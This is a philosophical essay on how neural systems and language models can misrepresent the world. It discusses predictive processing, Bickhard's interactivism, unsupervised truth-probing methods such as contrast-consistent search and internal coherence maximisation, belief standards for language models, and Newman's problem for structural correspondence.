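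Actions are harder for Pain and Mann's theory to accommodate. According to predictive processing, a trained rat presses a lever because its brain predicts the input that a pressed lever would cause, then moves the body until the errors disappear. They accept that this prediction at first misrepresents the lever. But nothing has gone wrong in the rat at that moment, and it would be odd to call a plan false because nobody has carried it out yet. Since their theory already allows signals to direct action, they could treat the prediction as an instruction, which can be unfulfilled without being false. Some prediction errors would then indicate that the world isn't yet as the rat needs it to be, rather than that a representation is inaccurate.

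Pain and Mann hold that the function of each model is, at a minimum, to reduce prediction error over the long term. Following Hohwy, they add that this amounts to representing the world accurately, because reducing prediction errors increases the mutual information between a system's states and the world. This equivalence needs qualification, because a robot that parks in front of a blank wall will make very few prediction errors, yet its states will carry almost no information about the rest of the building.

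A rat that behaved like this would starve, which suggests that a rat's models persist because they helped it find things like levers and food, and not just because they kept its errors low. This is a good teleosemantic explanation, and probably a better basis for content than error reduction itself. But it makes the standard of correctness depend again on the rat's history and surroundings, so the rat can't inspect that standard.

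### Error that the system can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, argues that something can represent for a system only if it can be in error *for that system*, which means the system must be able to detect the error. He therefore thinks a standard that only an outsider can apply isn't enough for representation.

Bickhard's own theory, in *Interactivism*, starts from the problem of choosing what to do. His example is a frog that could flick its tongue at either of two flies or at a worm, or could jump into the water to escape the shadow of a hawk. To choose, the frog must keep track of which of these interactions are currently possible. An inner indication that an interaction is possible can be true or false of the situation. If the frog tries the interaction and it doesn't go as indicated, the indication is, in Bickhard's words, "falsified for the organism itself".

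Bickhard's first reason for being dissatisfied with the other theories concerns history. *The Interactivist Model* discusses a lion that, like Swampman, springs into existence without a history. Its kidneys filter blood as well as any lion's, so Bickhard infers that functions which depend on history make no difference to what goes on in an animal. He defines a function by its contribution to keeping a system going now. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax and draws in the air it needs to keep burning. Two networks might have identical weights even though only one counts as mistaken about goldfish, because of how people trained it. Bickhard would presumably say that this isn't a mistake for the network if it makes no difference to anything the network does or could detect.

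The other reason concerns encodings. In Morse code, three dots stand for "s" only for people who already know the letter, the dots and the link between them. Bickhard holds that the same problem applies to nerve signals. Activity in the optic nerve may correspond to a table, but also to the light from the table, the tree it was made from and the sun that fed the tree, and nothing in the activity singles out one of these. He therefore separates *contact*, which is what a state responds to, from *content*.

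This gives another reading of the frog that snaps at a pellet. The frog's visual state *s* is in contact with small dark moving things. On Bickhard's view, it marks out a type of situation, which the frog's organisation links to the indication that it can flick its tongue and eat. The state doesn't represent flies or small dark things. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on what it anticipates. If it anticipates only catching and swallowing something, the interaction succeeds and there is no error. If it also anticipates some effect of food on the gut, the interaction fails, and the frog may register the failure. Fodor, whom Bielecka and Miłkowski quote in *Representationalism and Rationality*, thought that frogs cannot recover from this mistake, whereas Macbeth can find out that there is no dagger.

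The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski has adopted a version of Bickhard's demand. On his definition, as Facchin sets it out, a structural representation must resemble its target in structure, guide action towards the target, be able to do so while out of contact with it, and belong to a system that can detect when it is in error. The last condition is close to the one Adams and Maher draw from Haugeland, and it is open to the same complaint, that it confuses having a standard with being able to enforce it. The complaint is weaker against Bickhard because he is asking what makes an error matter to an animal, and an animal can't learn from an error it could never detect.

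For the indications Bickhard has in mind, a failed anticipation shows that the state was false, not just unhelpful. If an animal's inner state indicates that biting a berry will be followed by a sweet taste, and the taste is bitter, the indication was false. If the berry had tasted sweet and then poisoned the animal, the indication would have been true, though harmful to act on. So truth and usefulness can diverge on this theory too, although Bickhard explains representation by its role in choosing actions.

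The answer is different for a state such as *r*, if *r* represents that there is an obstacle within two metres. Suppose the robot creeps forward, expecting its bumper to touch something, and nothing happens. Perhaps *r* was wrong and there was only a painting on the floor, but *r* may also have been right when it occurred, if somebody pulled the crate away while the robot was moving. Or the robot may have seen only a painting, and a passer-by may put a foot in front of the bumper at the right moment, so that the anticipation succeeds although *r* was wrong. The outcome therefore tests *r* only together with assumptions about the floor, the wheels, the bumper and the next few seconds.

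Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that an action can fail because someone chose unsuitable means, because an accident intervened, or because she misrepresented her situation. In their example, a student, Alice, waits at a stop for a bus that the company has cancelled without her knowledge. Her waiting makes sense only if she falsely believes that the bus still runs. But suppose the bus still runs and has broken down two streets away. Her morning would go exactly as before, yet her belief would be true, so the bus's failure to arrive is evidence against the belief but can't refute it.

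The strength of the evidence depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the robot gives "near" a probability of 0.8 before it moves, and its bumper registers 95% of near obstacles and never registers a far one. If the bumper then registers nothing, the probability of "near" should fall to 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. If the switch is old and registers only half of near obstacles, the probability should fall only to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so "near" should remain more likely than "far". A robot that overrates its bumper will therefore abandon accurate states, for the same kind of reason that wrong likelihoods misled it in the fog.

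Failed anticipations do have one advantage over Kiefer and Hohwy's KL term. Whether the bumper touches something depends on what is in the corridor, whereas a divergence between two of the robot's own distributions needn't. By acting, the robot can also tell apart scenes that look alike from where it stands, such as a crate and a painting of one. But an animal that anticipates too little will miss many of its errors. Burge's rabbit-like animal bolts from an empty field and reaches its burrow safely. If it anticipated only that running would get it to the burrow, its anticipation was met, and it has no occasion to learn that there was no predator.

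Bielecka and Miłkowski point to a more demanding way of detecting errors than simple negative feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it switches the heating on, which requires no sensitivity to what its states represent. A more complex controller can monitor the accuracy of its model by checking whether the model is consistent with several sources of feedback. If the bumper sends no signal but the camera image has grown and the wheels have stalled, the conflict suggests that the bumper is at fault and *r* is not. The check can go wrong when the sources fail together. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book about misrepresentation, considers apparent counterexamples to the idea that a mind should make its representations as coherent as it can, but still defends coherence as a basis for "epistemic hygiene". The comparison is apt because coherence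 lowers the risk of error without ruling it out, as hygiene does with infection.

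## Coherence as a test of truth in language models

A robot can check its camera against its bumper, but a language model that takes in only text has no second sensor. Researchers can still give it a statement and its negation. If the question is clear-cut, exactly one of the two is true, so an internal state that represents truth should respond to them in opposite ways. Researchers can check this without knowing which one is true. If this check were enough to identify such a state, people could find out what a model represents as true even on subjects that writers usually get wrong, such as how long goldfish remember things.

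### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted one that wouldn't repeat the mistakes of the people who write a model's training text or rate its answers.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the language model on both and record its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, they subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from the activations for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe then converts a weighted sum of the resulting numbers into a probability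 that the text is true.

An ordinary probe learns from labels, whereas this one lowers a loss that contains none. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text, the loss for one question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term alone by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

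| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which means yes. If the two values are swapped, the average is 0.15, which means no, but the loss is the same. Swapping the probabilities for every question would therefore turn a probe that is always right into one that is always wrong, without changing its total loss.

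Burns and colleagues knew this. When they tested a probe, they used the known answers to choose the more accurate of the two readings, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to do without the answers in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false too. The group that contains the joined statement must be the false one.

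CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models on ten sets of questions, which covered subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. The average excludes a sixth model because its training had included most of the same sets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and an ordinary probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. So the activations contained a good deal of information about the right answers, and CCS found some of it without labels.

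In another test, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods in it. The result therefore does not establish that the model still represented the truth while imitating falsehoods.

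The consistency requirement may also have contributed little. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most and ignores whether the probabilities add up to 1. PCA scored 70.1%, so most of the success seems to come from pairing the texts, and only about one percentage point from the loss.

### Other features that pass the test

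Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Take any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let a probe give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the lowest value possible. A second theorem starts from any probe and reverses its answers to any chosen set of questions without changing the loss. (It uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

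The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a probe could compute every one of these features from a model's activations, or that training would settle on one of them. To find out what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each film review. The probes should have learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but their accuracy fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS, PCA and a clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was favourable.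 A probe trained on correct labels still did well, so the model's activations did contain that information.

In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answers for new texts about companies, though they were accurate about other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. When the prompt did state Alice's opinion, a model further trained to follow instructions resisted it until the prompt repeated it several times. Distractions therefore don't always mislead the probes, but whether a probe finds truth depends on how prominent truth is among the model's activations, which the loss does not control. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised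 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this problem to CCS's assumption that truth will be the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, and not the opinion itself. That would make the experiment weaker evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. The result would still count just as much against CCS, since a match between two words isn't truth either.

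A stricter consistency test might do better. It could require a probe to accept two statements joined with "and" only when it accepts both, and to reject them otherwise. This would rule out the reversed probe and many arbitrary features, but not a feature that tracks the beliefs of a consistent person such as Alice, who also rejects the joined statement if she rejects either part. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps language models predict what those people write. Burns had suggested that so few features would be this truth-like that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. But even to choose between two features, researchers would need a question on which the two differ and whose answer they already know.

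### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, get much better results by relying on something CCS doesn't use, namely the model's own predictions about labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a way of labelling a whole set of claims "True" or "False" that scores well on

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I$$

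Here *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ is its label. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model assigns high probability to each label given all the others. *I* is the number of contradictions between labels, and α, which starts at 50, sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims. Two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other two are a similar pair about cheating on programming tests and writing correct code. A sensible labelling and its exact reverse both contain no contradictions. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 under the sensible labelling but only 0.7 under the reversed one, because the examples show that the labels are reversed but the model was also trained on a great deal of text in which "true" means true.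 The sums of the log probabilities are then 4 ln 0.9, or about −0.42, and 4 ln 0.7, or about −1.43. Pre-training therefore leads ICM to choose the sensible labelling, whereas CCS couldn't distinguish between the two.

The count of contradictions is still needed. Given three claims labelled "True", the model may give a fourth "True" a probability of 0.95. Labelling all four "True" would then give the highest sum of log-probabilities, about −0.21. When Wen and colleagues removed the count, everything was labelled "True" almost every time on one of their tasks.

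Scoring every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches for a high-scoring one. It starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately, as one would expect if pre-training, rather than the starting labels, determines the result.

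The main experiments used Llama 3 models that had only been pre-trained. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also had to decide which of two replies to a request was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives the accuracy of models that learned from ICM's labels, models that learned from human labels, and the best CCS probe.

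| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

The Alpaca result is weaker evidence about truth than it looks, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people. ICM predicted that majority better than training on single judgements did, but it didn't discover something about helpfulness that people had missed. The blog posts are better evidence. The writers had reported their own gender, and human judges were right only 60% of the time, so ICM recovered information that the judges didn't have.

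TruthfulQA matters most here because a model that had only absorbed popular opinion should do badly on popular misconceptions. The model may have scored well because people write about myths to debunk them, so the word "False" often appears near a myth. Or it may have seen the questions and answers before. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's training text, but they point out that direct prompting was right only about 60% of the time, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

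### Where internal coherence maximisation fails

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, and asked ICM to label the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was perfectly consistent, but nothing in pre-training connected it with the words "better poem".

Their largest experiment trained a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores, on 5,000 pairs that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled using a version of ICM. On average, an assistant trained with these scores matched one trained with scores based on human labels, but it did worse at mathematics and code. The ICM reward model also judged replies less accurately on average than the one based on human labels. A coherent labelling can't bring out an ability that the model lacks. On two difficult sets of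 comparisons, the human-label version reached 66%, while most of the other versions were close to chance.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison using simpler unsupervised methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They found that increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 helped training on correct labels more than it helped the unsupervised methods, probably because larger training runs teach a model new things as well as drawing on what it has already learned. They also warn that unsupervised methods may fail where a false belief is common and consistent.

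Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on harder data and found none that performed reliably well. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, includes an experiment on LIAR, a collection of political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except a combination of several PCA probes produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. This distraction was already in the data, unlike the one involving Alice that Farquhar and colleagues planted.

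This result also shows that describing the task may achieve little. *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a shorter account of ICM, acknowledges that people must still describe what they want labelled. On LIAR, the description specified correctness, but the methods still followed political leaning.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements, partly because people disagree about which labels would be correct. If several moral outlooks are each consistent, a high score shows that the labels fit one of them, but it is not evidence that this outlook is right.

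### Four standards for belief

If coherence isn't enough, other requirements might be added. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling a language model's state belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most of the settled facts that the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since training text could have misled a model. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, would explain why models succeed.

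*Coherence* requires a model's internal state to respect logic and probability across combinations of sentences, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. For example, we can check that a probe doesn't label both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true, even though nobody knows which is correct.

*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between "is" and "is not" sentences about cities.

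*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one would rely on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined test, a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those for a false statement. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state to choose.

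The standards differ in whether one can apply them from the system's own states and inputs:

| Standard | System-internal? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No. Somebody must know the facts. |
| Coherence | Yes, once somebody has specified which sentences are negations or rewordings of each other. |
| Uniformity | Partly. One can compare directions across subjects, but needs known facts to show that each direction follows truth. |
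| Use | Partly. Altering a state shows whether the output depends on it, but judging that the new output is worse usually takes known facts. |

Accuracy connects the other three standards to the world. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to interpreting a foreign language. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once this assumption has fixed what the speaker's words are about, the interpreter can discover that the speaker is wrong about economics. Similarly, a reading of a model's representations that proves accurate on settled facts could reveal the model's errors on other subjects, if the reading is uniform enough to apply to them.

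Establishing whether it carries over is hard. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that other researchers had trained on correct labels. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences contained "not". Negations are easy to add to a training set, but separating truth from scientific consensus is much harder, because the facts everyone regards as settled are the ones on which scientists agree. A state that followed the consensus could meet all four standards and still be wrong wherever the consensus is wrong.

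### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that a model reaches an answer to a yes-or-no question in two ways, and that mistakes in one are independent of mistakes in the other. How much the agreement of the two answers is worth depends on how often each is right:

| Each answer is right | Both right | Both wrong | Chance of being right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 64% | 4% | 94% |
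| 50% of the time | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% of the time | 4% | 64% | 6% |

Agreement makes the answers more trustworthy if they tend to be right and less trustworthy if they tend to be wrong. The two answers agree 68% of the time in both the first and last rows, so a researcher can't tell from the agreement rate which kind of model they have. Agreement is weaker evidence if the answers tend to be wrong together, as with the robot's two estimates of distance.

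Whether a model's answers tend to be right depends on its training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint probability that the pre-trained model gives to a set of its answers. It proves that choosing more coherent answers improves a model when the pre-trained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. The search for coherent answers uses no labels, but the paper classes the complete procedure as semi-supervised because the training before it used data.

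Coherence among a language model's internal states is evidence of truth only where the training data already tie those states to the facts. Writing about arithmetic usually provides this tie, because people check their sums and tend to make different mistakes, so the correct answer fits best with everything else. Political writing is often organised by allegiance, so true-or-false labels that follow allegiance may fit together better than labels that follow the facts. For a question that nobody can answer, researchers can look for the tie by testing the model on similar questions with known answers, but they then have to assume that the result carries over.

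## What internal structure leaves open, and how experiments settle it

A language model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, because the text it learned from was biased. Even with richer input, such as video from a moving camera, a model that fits every frame perfectly can have every distance in the scene wrong.

### Distance from a moving camera

Suppose the robot has one camera and no wheel sensors, bumper or tape measure. If the camera's focal length is f pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at

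$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre of the image. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 1 m to the side and 10 m ahead appears at 50. The camera then moves 0.2 m sideways towards the point, which is now 0.8 m to the side and appears at 40. The same two images would result if every distance were twice as large, or half as large:

| Scene | To the side | Ahead | Camera movement | First image | Second image |
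|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half size | 0.5 m | 5 m | 0.1 m | 50 | 40 |
| Actual size | 1 m | 10 m | 0.2 m | 50 | 40 |
| Double size | 2 m | 20 m | 0.4 m | 50 | 40 |

This holds for every point in the scene and every later movement, so more images don't help.

The images do determine the ratios between distances. If the camera moves sideways by b, the point shifts by fb/Z pixels. Here the shift is 10 pixels, so the point is 50 times as far ahead as the camera moved. Another point that shifts by 5 pixels is twice as far ahead as the first. A network could correct errors in these ratios because they would make it predict the next image badly, but an error in scale alone would not affect its predictions.

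To fix the scale, the robot needs an external reference. If its wheels record a movement of 0.2 m, the point is 50 × 0.2 = 10 m ahead, and this sets all the other distances. A crate of known width would also work. But if the wheels slip and record 0.25 m instead, the robot will place the point 12.5 m ahead and everything else 25% too far away, and its model of the room will be just as consistent as before.

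In that case the robot's states are about metres and are wrong. A network that learned only from video, with no record of how far the camera moved, might have a state with the value 10 for the first point and 20 for the second, but nothing yet makes these values metres. The same values would fit a half-size copy of the room. A teleosemanticist could say that the states are about the real room because the training videos came from it. This appeal to the network's history settles which room the states are about, but not the unit.

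A robot could learn to express distances in turns of its own wheels instead of units from a tape measure. The anchor would then be a causal link between the wheels and the floor, and whether the robot was right would depend on how far a turn carried it.

### Newman's problem

The camera example assumes that the network's states stand for distances. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

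A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Suppose four states have activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and someone claims that their order mirrors an order among four towns. The towns might be ordered by population, rainfall or elevation. Four towns can be ordered in 24 ways, so any pairing of the states with the towns will match one of these orders.

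The trick works for any relation. Let S be the set of pairs of states (x, y) in which x is more active than y. Take any four things, such as a spoon, the Moon, Napoleon and the number 7, and let f pair each state with one of them. Then define a relation among the things by copying S across:

$$R = \{(f(x), f(y)) : (x,y) \in S\}$$

R has exactly the same structure as S. Claiming that the world contains *some* relation with the same structure as the network's states therefore amounts only to claiming that the world contains enough things.

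Counting only genuine relations, such as being further away or being a cause of something, excludes the spoon and the Moon. But this restriction isn't part of the structure, and it still leaves several candidates, because distance is a genuine relation and the images fitted three different sets of distances. Kiefer and Hohwy face the same difficulty, since they rely on structural correspondence to give hypotheses their content before they measure error. They can reply that sensory input ties a brain's model to the world, but the camera also had input, and the scale was still undetermined.

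Philosophers of science have encountered a version of this problem with scientific models. Ruyant explains that similarity makes the model of a simple pendulum a potential representation of every simple pendulum, so something else has to select one. The user's intention isn't enough, because if it were, nobody could misuse a model. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing a map of Lisbon, not using an inaccurate map of Brussels. Ruyant argues that norms of appropriate use select the target, and these are also external to the model.

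### Correspondences that explain success

Many philosophers who base representation on structure respond to Newman's problem by counting only the correspondences that a system exploits. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to text-only models. He sets two requirements for exploitation.

The first requirement is that later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second requirement is that success at some task must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but a better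 match wouldn't help the frog catch prey.

Rat place cells are a good candidate for meeting both requirements. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the connections matched the layout of a maze badly, the rat would take longer routes. The correspondence with the maze therefore explains the rat's success, whereas a correspondence with asteroids could not.

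Language models are harder to judge because the statistics of text also mirror the world. Researchers have found that activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. The network may be using similarities between the colours or patterns in how people use the words. Williams proposes distinguishing such possibilities by experiment. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

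What counts as an improvement depends on whether the model's task is to name the capital or to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to identify its task. He thinks the task after pre-training alone is to predict text, and that fine-tuning can make truth part of the task. His claim about fine-tuning is open to the same doubt about whether ratings follow the facts or only the raters' beliefs.

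A model that only has to predict text might still do so by representing real geography, so researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it succeeds because its representations match that geography or because they match patterns in the text.

Williams reviews experiments that supply parts of the evidence. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often moved it towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though in 37% of cases it had no effect. So later processing is sensitive to at least some relations between activations. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations for cities along directions that a probe had linked to latitude and longitude. Shifts away from a city's true position made the models much worse at naming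 its country, while shifts towards it helped only slightly. But these models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics.

Exploitation answers Newman's problem better than it answers the problem of scale. Suppose the robot brakes when its state for the distance to a crate falls below its state for its own stopping distance. Doubling both values doesn't change when it brakes, so its success depends only on their ratio. If the robot also had to follow an instruction to stop two metres from a wall, its success would depend on the unit. A task therefore fixes a state's content only as far as success at that task requires.

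### Agreement between models

If different networks independently learn the same structure, that structure may come from the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each model, they measured how similar its activations were for every pair of inputs in a set. They then compared these similarities across models, which works even if the models have different numbers of units. The similarities matched more closely among larger and more capable models, and matched somewhat even between text models and image models.

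Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses results of this kind to argue that language models learn more than syntax and how the words of a text relate to each other. Researchers have matched up the words of two languages without a dictionary because the words form such similar patterns in both, and he argues that this would be impossible if models learned nothing more. He distinguishes weak reference, to things as some other system represents them, from strong reference, to the things themselves, and claims only that there is good evidence for the weak kind.

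This answers part of Newman's problem. When we have two irregular structures, there may be only one good way to fit them together. The English word "dog" matches the German "Hund" because no other German word has the same pattern of neighbours. But somebody has to provide the second structure, and the match is only as good a guide to the world as that structure is.

Two robots that learned from the same video would agree about every ratio of distances, but neither could determine the scale. Adding a thousand more robots of the same kind wouldn't help. If one of them had measured a length, the others could get the scale by aligning their models with its model. Agreement can therefore pass on the result of an external measurement, but it can't replace the measurement. It can also pass on mistakes, since models that learn from similar text are likely to share the myth about goldfish.

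The agreement may also be weaker than it first appeared. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger activation spaces contain more chance correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. They interpret the more modest similarities that remained as agreement on local structure that matters for particular tasks.

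### The "no miracles" argument

Some philosophers of science argue that we should believe in things nobody can see directly, such as electrons, because theories about them make accurate new predictions. Hilary Putnam held that this success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) extend the argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Networks often do well on inputs unlike any particular training example, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' inner states probably correspond to things in the world.

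The argument's strength depends on how common success is. Suppose that networks which capture the relevant features of the world succeed 95% of the time, and other networks succeed 5% of the time. If half of all networks in a field succeed, then half must capture the features, and a successful network has a 95% chance of being one of them. If only 6% succeed, then only about 1% capture the features, and the chance for a successful network falls to about 18%. Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues include the frequency of success in their version of the argument about AI.

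Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, object that success on unseen inputs is usually less surprising than it sounds. A theory *accommodates* a fact if somebody built the theory to fit it, and *predicts* a fact if the theory fits it without having been built to. Training selected the network to handle many of the patterns in a new image, so its answer about that image may not be a prediction in this sense.

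They illustrate this with a network trained on slides prepared at one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph-node tissue. They measured how often it scored a random image with a metastasis higher than a random image without one. Guessing would give 0.5. On new slides from the same hospital, the network achieved 0.98, but it could have done as well by learning something about how the hospital stained its slides. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which stained its slides differently, it achieved 0.94. The second result is much better evidence that the network responds to the tumours, or to something that accompanies them in both hospitals.

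Pizzochero and Ratti nevertheless classify most of the correct answers at the second hospital as largely accommodation. They scored each image from 0 to 1 by how far its activations lay from those of the most similar training images. When they compared each image with ten training images, the median score was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network therefore tended to fail on images unlike its training images. They conclude that the network's success is no miracle, because training selected it for the patterns its success depends on.

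The scores don't establish that much, because they measure similarity by the network's own activations. A network that recognised metastases perfectly might respond to all of them in almost the same way, in which case every correct answer would score close to zero and perfect generalisation would look like pure accommodation. Selection and correspondence are also compatible explanations, since training may have selected the network because it responded to tumours.

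The camera example sets a firmer limit on the argument. Images don't depend on scale, so a network that doubled all distances would predict the images of new rooms as well as one with the true distances, and its success would be no miracle. Success is evidence only for the features of a model that it depends on. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines a world model as one that preserves the structure of the process that produces the data, though it may leave out detail. The paper likewise does not assume that a network with perfect accuracy has a world model.

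### When researchers call a network state wrong

Researchers who study the insides of networks describe particular states as mistaken. In practice, many of them use conditions like the three Harding proposed. Under Harding's conditions, a state represents a property in the context of a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

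Information alone leaves too many candidates for what a representation is about. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface. The condition about use narrows the choice, but only once someone has specified the task. Williams notes that Harding is content to stipulate the task, whereas he himself looks for it in the system's history.

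Geiger and colleagues make the idea of use more precise with *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a simple circuit describes what a network does. Suppose a network is given two shapes and then two faces, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Two squares followed by two smiles should get "yes", and so should a square and a circle followed by a smile and a frown. A simple circuit for this task has two inner variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the faces match, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

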